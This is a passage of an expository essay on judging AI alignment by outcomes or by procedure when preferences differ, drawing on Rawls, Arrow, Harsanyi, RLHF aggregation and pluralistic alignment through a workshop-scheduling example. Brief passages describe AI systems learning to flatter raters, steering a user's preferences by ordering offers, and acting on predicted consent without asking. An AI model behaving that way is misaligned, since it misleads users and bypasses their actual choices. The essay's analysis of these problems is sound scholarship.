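# Judging AI by outcomes or by procedure when people's preferences differ and change

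## What it means to judge AI by outcomes or by procedure

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. When one system serves many people who want different things, its designers need a standard for judging whether it serves them well. There are two broad kinds. An outcome-based criterion judges the system by the results it brings about, such as who ends up with how much. A procedural criterion judges it by how those results came about, for instance by whether each person affected could refuse. Philosophers and economists debated the same choice for markets and governments long before it arose for software, and much of their work applies to AI.

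Imagine a cooperative with three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who share a workshop that opens for 60 hours a week. Ana builds furniture and likes to work in the mornings. Ben repairs bicycles in the evenings. Chloe varnishes instruments and doesn't much mind which hours she gets, as long as the air is free of dust. They use an AI system to assign the hours. They could have it gather what information it can about each member, decide on a fair division of the hours and post a timetable. Or they could start with 20 hours each, spread evenly over the week, and have the system propose swaps that any member may refuse. A member who dislikes the timetable can complain that her share is too small or badly placed, while one who dislikes the result of the swaps can complain about the process, for example that nobody asked her or that she had no way to refuse.

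### Preferences, shares and swaps

A preference is one person's ranking of one option above another. The workshop has plural preferences, which differ between people and do not reduce to one shared ranking. Ana prefers mornings to evenings, Ben prefers evenings to mornings, and the workshop has no ranking of its own. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the same point about AI in general, that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) argues that a designer cannot solve this by keeping only what everybody agrees on, because the overlap shrinks quickly as the number of people grows, until little remains except words like justice and welfare, which are too coarse to instruct a machine. The members also have changing preferences,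 which they revise over time, with or without the influence of an AI system. Ben, for example, may lose his day job and come to prefer mornings.

Distributive justice is fairness in how benefits and burdens are shared. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) sorts the main Western accounts of it into six conceptions. Even in a three-person workshop, several of these can conflict over the timetable. Chloe might get extra hours on the basis of need, because varnishing takes longest, or Ben might get them on the basis of achievement, because his repairs earn the most. A utilitarian would pick whichever timetable produced the most total well-being for the three members. Each of these is a defensible reading of "fair division", but they can lead to different timetables from the same facts. Whoever sets the system to aim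 at a fair division has to choose one, perhaps by specifying a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one score. Another of the six conceptions, held by the philosopher Robert Nozick, doesn't prescribe any particular timetable. He argued that whatever results from free exchange between consenting parties is just, and he rejected what he called patterned principles, which require shares to follow some feature of people, such as need or merit.

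A person's endowment is the goods, money and rights they hold before trading begins, here 20 hours each. Suppose the system proposes that Ana give Ben four of her evening hours for four of his morning hours, and both accept. If Chloe is unaffected, the swap is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off by their own judgment and nobody worse off. Everyone still has 20 hours, so an outcome-based criterion that counted only hours would show no change, even though Ana and Ben are happier with their week.

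But suppose Ana now planes timber just before Chloe's varnishing slot, and the dust settles on Chloe's work. Economists call this an externality, an effect of a trade on someone who was not a party to it. The swap leaves Chloe worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement, even though everyone the system asked said yes. The right to refuse protected only Ana and Ben, because the system did not ask Chloe.

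### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. They differ in whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure, and in whether the procedure is sure to reach that result.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake among several people who consider equal pieces fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the others will pick the larger pieces first, the cutter gets the largest piece he can by cutting equally. Anyone could state the standard before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, where much of practical interest is at stake.

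The workshop suggests one reason why. Suppose Chloe divides the week into mornings, afternoons and evenings, three bundles of 20 hours that she values equally. If Ana wants evenings that month and picks first, Ben picks second and gets 20 hours he cannot use, even though everyone followed the rules. The procedure was guaranteed to work for the cake because everyone wanted more of it, but that guarantee is lost when people want different things.

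A criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. The standard is again clear, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of legal rules is sure to achieve this, and a court may convict an innocent man even when no one has done anything wrong. An AI system that aims at a fair division is in much the same position. Its designers have a standard for the right timetable and a method that comes close to meeting it but will sometimes fail. Rawls treats utilitarian institutions the same way, as more or less imperfect means to the greatest balance of satisfaction.

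Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. He calls a bet fair when its expected gain is zero. If Ana and Ben toss a coin for one hour of workshop time, each is equally likely to gain or lose an hour, so the expected gain is ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0. After enough tosses, Ana might hold 35 hours and Ben 5. Any split of their 40 hours is possible, and Rawls would call each one fair, or at least not unfair, provided that both bet voluntarily, nobody cheated and the starting conditions were fair. There is no correct split to check the result against. Only pure procedural justice lacks such a separate test, which both the cake and the trial need.

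It comes with two conditions, and the first is that people must actually carry out the procedure. Rawls is explicit that a distribution is not just merely because fair bets could have led to it, since fair bets could have led to almost anything. This matters more for AI than it did for his gamblers, because a system with a good model of Ana may predict that she would accept a swap and make it without asking her. The timetable would be identical to the one she would have agreed to, but on Rawls's account the fairness of the procedure would not pass to the result, because nobody carried out the procedure.

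The other condition is a just background. For shares in society at large, Rawls requires a just constitution and just economic institutions before anyone may leave the results alone, and even then he says only that the outcome is just so long as it falls within a certain range. His requirements include the difference principle, which permits inequalities only where they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He also puts justice before efficiency. Suppose Ana had started with 40 hours because she founded the cooperative. No series of Pareto improvements could leave her worse off than she began, but Rawls would permit changes that did if the starting point was unjust. So Rawls's view supports a pure swapping scheme less than the gambling example seems to.

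Rawls does promise that a fair scheme will require much less information, because nobody has to track the "endless variety of circumstances" and the shifting positions of particular people. When Ben's working hours change, he looks for a swap, and no one has to recompute the ideal timetable. Rawls contrasts this with allocative justice, which divides a given stock of goods among people with known desires who did not produce it and have no prior claims on it. In that case, it is natural to go by needs or to maximize satisfaction. The choice of approach for the workshop seems to depend on whether its hours are like those goods. If the three members paid for the building and keep it running, they have claims that a needs-based timetable would override, but the case for going by need is much stronger if a donor left them the building last week.

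Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, so applying his ideas to software requires a further argument. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attempt one in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* by treating automated decision-making as a small-scale social institution. They observe that earlier research on fair algorithms mostly checked outcomes or statistics about outcomes, even when researchers described it in terms of process. In a linear model with five variables, they marked certain causal paths as objectionable, such as the direct effect of a protected feature (race, for example) on the prediction, and then applied published methods for cancelling those effects. The methods also altered parts of the model that nobody had objected to, by amounts that varied from one solution to the next, and there was no obvious reason to prefer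 any of the solutions. This toy example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in deployed systems, but the mechanism is fairly general, and forcing a result to look right can alter parts of the process that were fine.

### Why the choice matters for AI

A human manager of the workshop would face most of these difficulties too. They grow as more people depend on a single system. LaCroix proposes that alignment gets harder as a system takes on more kinds of task, in more settings, for a more varied public, because the system becomes harder to check and people disagree more about what it should do. He presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem, and supports it mainly by contrasting cases. Unlike a general-purpose chatbot, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a narrow target that scientists could state precisely, and few people had a stake in how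 it was pursued.

Designers also have to specify an objective before the system meets the people it will serve, and that objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. LaCroix's example is predictive policing. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but nobody can measure future crime, so developers train the model on past arrests, which track police activity better than they track crime. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the model sends more officers there, and those officers make more arrests. A procedural criterion also requires someone to settle things in advance, including the endowments, who counts as affected by a swap, and what happens after a refusal, but it seems to require less knowledge of what each person wants.

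Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they rate higher. Combining these ratings can hide differences between people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that RLHF imposes a single objective on people with plural preferences and systematically under-serves minority groups. The experiments used controlled preference data and fixed groupings, so they isolate the fault but don't measure its size in commercial products. The paper calls the fault procedural, yet its evidence is that some groups get worse outcomes. That makes RLHF more like Rawls's example of a trial, where the result can be checked against a separate standard, than his example of a fair bet, where any result is fair if the procedure was followed.

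Judging by outcomes and judging by procedure can both miss a system's influence on what people want. Ana likes mornings, but if the system that proposes her hours each week always shows her the latest slots first, and she takes them because they are there, within a year she may prefer late slots to early ones. An outcome-based score will then show her as well satisfied, even though she never got the mornings she originally wanted. The procedural record will also look faultless, because she accepted every offer.

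### Fair principles instead of true ones

In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, made the most influential argument for bringing procedure into AI alignment. He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the correct moral theory and program it in. He doubts that any current theory is the whole truth, because each leading candidate either gives very counterintuitive answers in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if one were true, its supporters could not convince everyone through evidence and reason, since reasonable people hold different beliefs about value (a point he takes from Rawls). Building the theory into powerful machines would then mean imposing it on those who disagree.

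He considers several ways of finding them. One is to look for principles that different traditions already endorse for their own reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. Another is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance and consider what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. A third is to combine individual views through voting or another method of social choice. Each approach has problems. The most widely supported rights mostly forbid things and give little guidance on what to pursue. Before people can vote on principles, someone must decide who votes and how, which could lead to a regress.

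Gabriel argues for a procedure for choosing principles, but leaves open whether the principles themselves concern outcomes. He suggests that people behind the veil might well choose a rule about outcomes, that AI must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. In later work he holds that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must promote substantively fair outcomes as well as meet a standard of public justification. In 2025 Gabriel and Keeling returned to fair processes in *A Matter of Principle?* and objected that the popular formula of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant ignores the need to justify a system to the people whose lives it affects.

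AI developers already have procedures, such as polling the public, collecting ratings and writing constitutions for their models, but having a procedure is not enough. *Justice After Identity* notes that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov went further in an article that MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarizes. They examined crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI (training a model against a written list of principles) and concluded that none of them gives morally controversial outputs enough political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

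"Procedure" also covers quite different powers. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), a study of agents that must choose together among options with uncertain payoffs, ties legitimacy to equal voice. Equal voice does not give anyone a right to refuse, so Ana and Ben could outvote Chloe two to one and leave her with the hours after midnight, even though she had as much voice as they did. The economist Robert Sugden works in a tradition that treats the market as a space for voluntary exchange, where what matters is each person's freedom to take or leave an offer. That freedom is worth little to someone who never receives an offer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises this problem for auctions between AI agents, which leave out anyone without an agent taking part.

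The choice of criterion depends partly on whether anyone can specify a target distribution for people with plural and changing preferences, and keep to it as they trade and change their minds. If not, an outcome-based criterion may require something that no designer can deliver. Another consideration is whether a right to refuse protects people any better. That depends on whether they can really refuse, which means understanding the offer and being able to turn it down without much hardship or the loss of something essential. Ben can refuse a swap and keep his 20 hours, but someone who would lose the workshop by refusing has much less protection, even with the same button on the screen.

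## Giving an AI system a target distribution

To judge the workshop's system by outcomes, someone has to decide which timetable is best for Ana, Ben and Chloe as a group. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) examines what this would mean for AI in general. It calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. He learns that it increases political polarization but leaves it running. The model is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it isn't socially aligned.

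The difference between the two is externalities. Social alignment means striking the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose. Some externalities can remain, since a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having if it creates enough value. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal version in which society has a complete ranking of the options the system might face, and itself builds, operates and fully controls the system. They admit that nobody can achieve this in practice. Even a perfectly altruistic operator wouldn't be a safe substitute for society, because he would become a dictator as soon as society's preferences changed or turned out to differ from what he thought they were.

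### Three ways to score a timetable

A social welfare function would provide the complete ranking. It suits AI developers because they already train systems to maximize a number. Suppose the cooperative is considering three timetables, and the system has a welfare score for each member under each.

| Timetable | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 60 |
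| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| Z | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 120 |

X is best under the utilitarian rule, which adds up the scores. Y is best under maximin, which ranks options by their lowest score. Z is best under the Nash product, which multiplies the scores together and so responds to proportional changes. Moving from Z to X raises Ana's score by half but cuts Chloe's to a third of its value, so the product falls from 120 to 60.

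Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, put all three rules into one family, with a parameter α for how strongly the designer dislikes inequality:

W = ( (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people and uᵢ is each person's score. At α = 0, W is the average score, which ranks options the same way as the sum. At α = 1, W is defined as the nth root of the product of the scores, and as α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score. In the workshop, X is best for α below about 0.4, Z is best from there to just under 4, and Y is best above that. The designer can't determine which α to use from the members' scores.

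The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify doing so in RLHF. The theorem assumes that each person's choices between risky prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's choices do too. It also assumes that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. This ranking gives no weight to whether people had a fair chance. If Ana and Ben both want a spare hour and each would gain 2 points of utility from it, the expected sum is the same whether the system gives Ana the hour outright or tosses a coin, but many people would think the coin toss fairer.

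Some researchers prefer to use the product of people's welfare scores. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) rejects the usual description of the product as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because such a trade-off already assumes that different people's welfare is comparable. It argues that the product captures both fairness and efficiency at once. But the product also falls to zero if any one person's score is zero. *GTAlign* (2025), which trains an assistant on the square root of the user's welfare times the model's, counts this as an advantage, since neither side can do well while the other gets nothing. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses the sum instead, because one person at zero would keep both the product and the lowest score at zero however well everyone else did.

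All of these rules depend on how the system measures welfare. Suppose Chloe's scores come from a survey with a scale ten times as fine as the others', so that she has 10, 40 and 30 instead of 1, 4 and 3. Her preferences are the same. The sums are now 27 for X, 48 for Y and 43 for Z, so Y replaces X as the best timetable by the sum. The lowest scores are 5, 4 and 5, so X and Z tie under maximin. Only the product still gives Z, because multiplying one person's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten.

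The product also has a weakness, because its ranking of the options depends on where each person's zero is set. If 10 points are added to each of Chloe's original scores, the products become 660, 224 and 520, so X is now best. The ranking by sum doesn't change, since every total rises by the same 10 points. The sum requires a unit of welfare that means the same for everyone, maximin requires comparable levels, and the product requires a meaningful zero for each person. One natural zero is the person's outside option, which is what they have if they refuse the offer.

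Preferences also change. If Ana takes a morning job, and her score for X drops from 12 to 3 while the other original scores stay the same, the sum for X falls to 9 and Z is best with 16. If the cooperative had been using X, the system would now move everyone to Z, and Chloe's week would change even though she still has the same preferences. Each such move also requires new scores from everyone, which is close to what the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no central planner could collect. The scores may also depend on the system, if its own suggestions helped change what Ana wants.

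### Gabriel's theory of justice for AI

We don't need to know whether Chloe's 3 feels the same as Ana's 3 if we compare something other than welfare. Rawls's difference principle applies to what he called social primary goods, which include income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, although economists often call maximin over welfare Rawlsian. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies the principle to AI using these primary goods.

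Gabriel first has to show that principles of distributive justice apply to software at all, since Rawls reserved them for the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions and how they fit together. He argues that this structure now consists partly of AI systems, which help decide who gets bail, welfare payments, housing and loans. Rawls thought major institutions needed regulating because a long series of individually acceptable choices can leave some people so badly off that they have to take whatever the rich and powerful offer. Gabriel thinks AI now affects whether this happens. A credit-scoring system can help bring about its own prediction, because someone it marks as a risk pays more for a loan and is then more likely to default.

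Four requirements follow. Institutions must be able to justify their systems publicly, in terms that people with different moral beliefs could accept, so a company's private goals are not enough. The systems must respect basic liberties, to which Gabriel suggests adding privacy. They must support fair equality of opportunity, which means that people of similar ability should have roughly similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class. Finally, they must satisfy the difference principle. A system fails this test if it makes the worst-off people worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. Passing is much harder, because the system must make them at least as well off as any alternative design would. Taxing the winners afterwards doesn't guarantee that a system meets this standard, since a better design might have prevented losses of standing and self-respect that money can't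 make up for.

This is probably the strongest outcome-based proposal for AI in public institutions. It gives developers a reason to compare designs before release, and they can do so without knowing what everyone wants. But they must know how the worst-off would fare under systems that nobody has built, a question Gabriel himself calls challenging. Counting goods also misses gains like the one Ana and Ben made by swapping hours. Gabriel's argument is less conclusive for systems outside the basic structure, presumably including a workshop timetable, though he holds that these must at least be compatible with just institutions.

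### Arrow's theorem and its assumptions

Often a system doesn't have welfare scores and knows only how people rank the options. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a ranking for society can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for any rankings that people might have.
- *Transitivity.* The result is a consistent ranking of all the options, so if society puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
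- *Pareto.* If everybody prefers X to Y, so does society.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How society ranks X against Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y.
- *No dictator.* There is no single person whose strict preferences always become society's.

Majority voting, for example, can violate transitivity. Suppose Ana ranks the timetables X, Y, Z, while Ben ranks them Y, Z, X and Chloe ranks them Z, X, Y. Then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

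Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The people who rate a model's answers are the voters, the answers are the options, and the developer needs a rule for combining the ratings. Even if the raters perfectly represented the public, no rule would meet all of Arrow's conditions. Two developers with the same ratings could train different models by using different rules, so Mishra recommends that developers publish their rule along with the model. He also concludes that nobody can align one model with everyone by democratic means, and that developers should build narrower models for particular groups.

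The recommendation to publish seems right, but the case for narrow models doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem alone. The theorem applies even to two people and three options, so a smaller group only helps if its members think more alike. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model trained on ratings has a hidden dictator. A developer can give up one of the other conditions instead, and the useful question is which one.

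One way to avoid Arrow's result is to relax unrestricted domain. If the members disagreed only about opening time, and each liked hours less the further they were from a favourite, majority voting among the three would never produce a cycle. Another way is to relax independence, which common voting rules violate. But the theorem depends largely on using only rankings. Chloe's ranking is Y, Z, X whether she slightly dislikes X or can't work under it at all. If the system has welfare scores that are comparable between people, adding them up gives a transitive ranking that satisfies Pareto, has no dictator, and compares X and Y using only people's scores for X and Y. The table of welfare scores therefore avoids Arrow's result, but it requires deciding how many of Ana's points one of Chloe's is worth.

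Mishra also draws on the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can always satisfy Pareto and give at least two people the final say over some private matter. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each has the final say over his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, yet both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. Mishra adapts the story to two raters and a chatbot's statements about a political party, though the conflict doesn't arise with the rankings he gives them. That flaw doesn't affect the theorem, which is a problem for procedural criteria too. A right to refuse is a final say of this kind, and when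 everyone uses theirs, they may end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have had.

Korinek and Balwit respond to Arrow by replacing the complete ranking with a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others open. For example, people may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about which of B and C is better. A system is socially aligned if it never goes against the part of the ordering that people agree on. Near-universal agreement may be enough, such as the agreement that saving lives is good or that discriminating against minorities is bad. Human rights and the European Union's data protection rules record some of this agreement. Where people disagree, society may want to leave the choice to operators, or it may need governance to settle the conflict.

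In the workshop, this rules out little. A timetable W with scores (2, 2, 2) is out, because all three members would be better off under Y or Z. But Ana prefers X to Z and Z to Y, and Chloe's order is the reverse, so the members don't all agree on how to rank any two of X, Y and Z. If two votes out of three were enough, Y would lose to both X and Z over the objection of Chloe, who likes it best. Disputes over shares are generally like this, since giving one person more usually means giving someone else less. A partial ordering can keep an AI system away from outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, but it helps little in deciding how to divide things. Korinek and Balwit add that agreement tends to shrink as groups get larger.

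### The hidden formula in pooled ratings

Developers who train on pooled ratings are using an aggregation rule, whether or not they chose one. In standard RLHF, the developer fits a single score u to each answer so that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). This treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters want different things and the model doesn't know who gave which rating, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count, which is a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

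Among the original three timetables, Ana and Ben both prefer X to Y and Z to Y, so under this rule X and Z each beat Y with probability 2/3. Between X and Z, Ana chooses X, Chloe chooses Z and Ben doesn't mind, so each wins half the time. The average for both X and Z is (2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 7/12, and for Y it is 4/12. Multiplying Chloe's scores by ten changes nothing, because a comparison records only which option she prefers. The result therefore doesn't depend on arbitrary scales, but it also doesn't reflect how much anyone has at stake.

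It also rewards lying. If Ana falsely claims to prefer Y to Z, the count for Z falls to 5/12 and the count for Y rises to 6/12, which breaks the tie in her favour by leaving X ahead with 7/12. The order of X and Z has changed although nobody changed their answer about them, which also violates Arrow's independence condition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem of stakes with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college in the United States. Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 point of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% each gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so mentioning it does more good than harm. But users prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so RLHF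 trains the chatbot to leave it out.

The same paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples. The ranking can be recovered in some cases, notably when people's differences have the same random pattern for every option, but a developer can't assume that this holds. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always an improvement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

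One proposed method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where raters disagree. It was tested on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained the standard way on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Estimating ranges and scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced that figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The raters in this test disagreed because they had different instructions, so the results don't show how well the method handles people with different values. Developers who penalize controversial answers are also choosing whose objections count.

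Small technical decisions can change the voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This produces Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, so a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. Under Borda, the number of similar answers can also affect the ranking. If the system drafts a copy of Z that is slightly worse for everyone, Z beats the copy in every comparison and pulls ahead of X, although nobody has changed their mind about either timetable.

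Developers can instead make the formula for combining preferences explicit. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues did this in 2024 by learning a separate reward for each party and then training one model to maximize the sum, product or minimum of those rewards. This at least lets people debate the choice of formula, but it requires information about each party that pooled comparisons don't contain. A formula must also still handle situations that no rater considered, which is why Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract.

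### Pluralistic alignment

Another response is to stop looking for a single best answer. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism for language models. A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.) A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a perspective the user chooses, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 30% of that population would answer yes, the model answers yes 30% of the time.

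With each of the three kinds, the designer still has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives are acceptable or which population the model should match. Matching a population also reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't claim that one model can have all three kinds at once.

They also found signs that ordinary alignment training makes models less pluralistic. They compared several models' answers with survey answers from people in different countries, using a distance measure on which 0 means the two distributions are identical. For Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple choice, so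 the result is better evidence about the training method than about current products.

Later work has tried to build pluralism into AI systems, with mixed results. *VITAL* (2025) used health questions to test a method in which a main model works with several smaller models that represent different communities. Simply prompting a model did better at covering the range of views and following a given perspective, but the multi-model method was more competitive at matching the distribution of views in a population. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives without the help of other models.

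Pluralism works best where each person can use a different answer. A chatbot can explain the cases for X, Y and Z and let each member choose among them, but the cooperative can follow only one timetable in a given week. For shared decisions, Sorensen and colleagues propose modeling each member of a chosen "jury" separately and maximizing a welfare function over them. This still requires choosing α, and they note that it assumes people's values are commensurable, meaning that one can trade them off on a common scale.

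### Proportionality over time

Even when only one timetable is possible each week, the members could take turns getting the one they prefer. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this for systems that use the same rule repeatedly. The rule scores each item by weighting its features, then ranks the items by score. Each person has their own preferred weights, and the designer has to combine them into one set. The paper proposes the standard that a group making up 40% of the population should agree with at least 40% of the pairwise rankings in the long run.

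Suppose the cooperative has grown to 100 members and the system ranks their requests for slots. Sixty members want to put the better-paid jobs first, and forty want to put them last. The usual method averages everyone's weights, which gives 0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. Only the sign affects the ranking, so the better-paid jobs always come first and the forty never get the order they want.

Baharav and colleagues use the angular mean instead. They treat each set of weights as a direction in space and choose the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to everyone's preferred directions, with each group counting in proportion to its size. Here the two groups' directions are 180 degrees apart, and the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, the share of pairs on which two sets of weights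 agree is 1 minus the angle between them divided by 180. The angular mean therefore agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%, exactly in proportion to their numbers. They prove that, when items are spread this way, the angular mean meets the standard for nearly any mix of groups.

This result is surprising because a single fixed rule seems too rigid to share decisions fairly. In this extreme example, though, a rule can be 72 degrees away from "better-paid first" only if it puts most of its weight on some other feature, such as the length of the job, which neither group asked about (about 0.95, against 0.31 for pay). Ranking by an irrelevant feature agrees with anybody about half the time, so part of the minority's 40% is coincidence. Agreement also counts every pair equally, so the minority could win the comparisons they hardly care about while losing the important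 ones.

Baharav and colleagues show that no fixed rule of this kind can guarantee proportionality within every batch of items, though the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger. They also tested the idea on three datasets of real people's preferences. People mostly agreed in the original data, and every method did well, including the ordinary average. In subsets selected for more disagreement, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the average, and a voting method that can adjust from batch to batch did better still. This work assumes that each person's weights are known and fixed, so if people changed their minds, a new calculation would be needed, and their past losses wouldn't carry over.

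### A floor beneath preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think that most of this work is wrong to start from people's preferences, because preferences can be bad even when people agree on them. Raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, so a model trained for approval learns to flatter. In a place where bribery is normal, a model aligned with local preferences would help people pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI to a minimum standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Competence would be the objective, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would be constraints on how the system may pursue it.

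A system whose only objective was good results might learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because confident patients take their medicine more reliably. Kazeev and Phan rule this out with a constraint that applies however much good the exaggeration would do. If no answer satisfies all the constraints, they think the system should decline to answer. They also would not let the people affected negotiate the floor, as some contractualists propose, because negotiators whose values violate it might agree to lower it.

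Their case seems strongest for accuracy, because people can check a forecast or a medical claim against facts. It is weaker for lawfulness, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Kazeev and Phan reply that lawfulness, as they use the word, means applying rules predictably and impartially and doesn't imply that every law is good. They also allow a model to refuse when a government orders it to assert something false. They accept that a commercial assistant can't be perfectly strict, and would settle for a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's.

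Above the floor, they allow pluralism across what they call legitimate value tradeoffs. Advice about education could aim at higher earnings, more autonomy or stronger civic life, and they don't claim that the floor determines which aim to choose. It wouldn't determine which timetable to choose either. The cooperative could lawfully adopt X, Y or Z, and a competent system could describe all three accurately and honestly, including that Chloe gets 1 point under X and 4 under Y.

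## Hayek, Nozick and the claim that no distribution can be kept

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote for timetable Z. Their cooperative can choose a distribution and live by it, but Friedrich Hayek and Robert Nozick both argued that a whole society can't. People who call distributive justice infeasible may mean that nobody knows enough to work out who should get what, that people upset any distribution as soon as they are free to trade, or that people with different aims will never agree on a standard for sharing things out. An answer to one of these claims may not answer the others, and AI affects each of them differently.

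### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Three people can find out most of what they need by talking to each other, but Hayek was writing about economies of millions, in a debate about whether a socialist planner could use resources sensibly without market prices. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he accepted that if someone knew everybody's preferences and all the available means, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of logic. He objected that nobody ever has this information. Each person knows a little about their own circumstances, and this knowledge often changes too fast for anyone to collect it centrally and use it well, according to a reconstruction of his argument in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026). For example, Chloe can tell by touch whether a coat of varnish is ready for the next one, and Ben knows which customer will be furious if a bicycle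 isn't ready by Friday. Neither would think to put this in a survey, and it will be out of date by next week.

Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes his example of tin, which becomes scarcer because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. The price goes up, and people who use tin use less of it without needing to know which of these happened.

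The economist Oskar Lange thought a planner could imitate this. According to *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), he proposed that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them during a shortage and lowering them during a surplus. This is a simple algorithm that the workshop's system could run every week.

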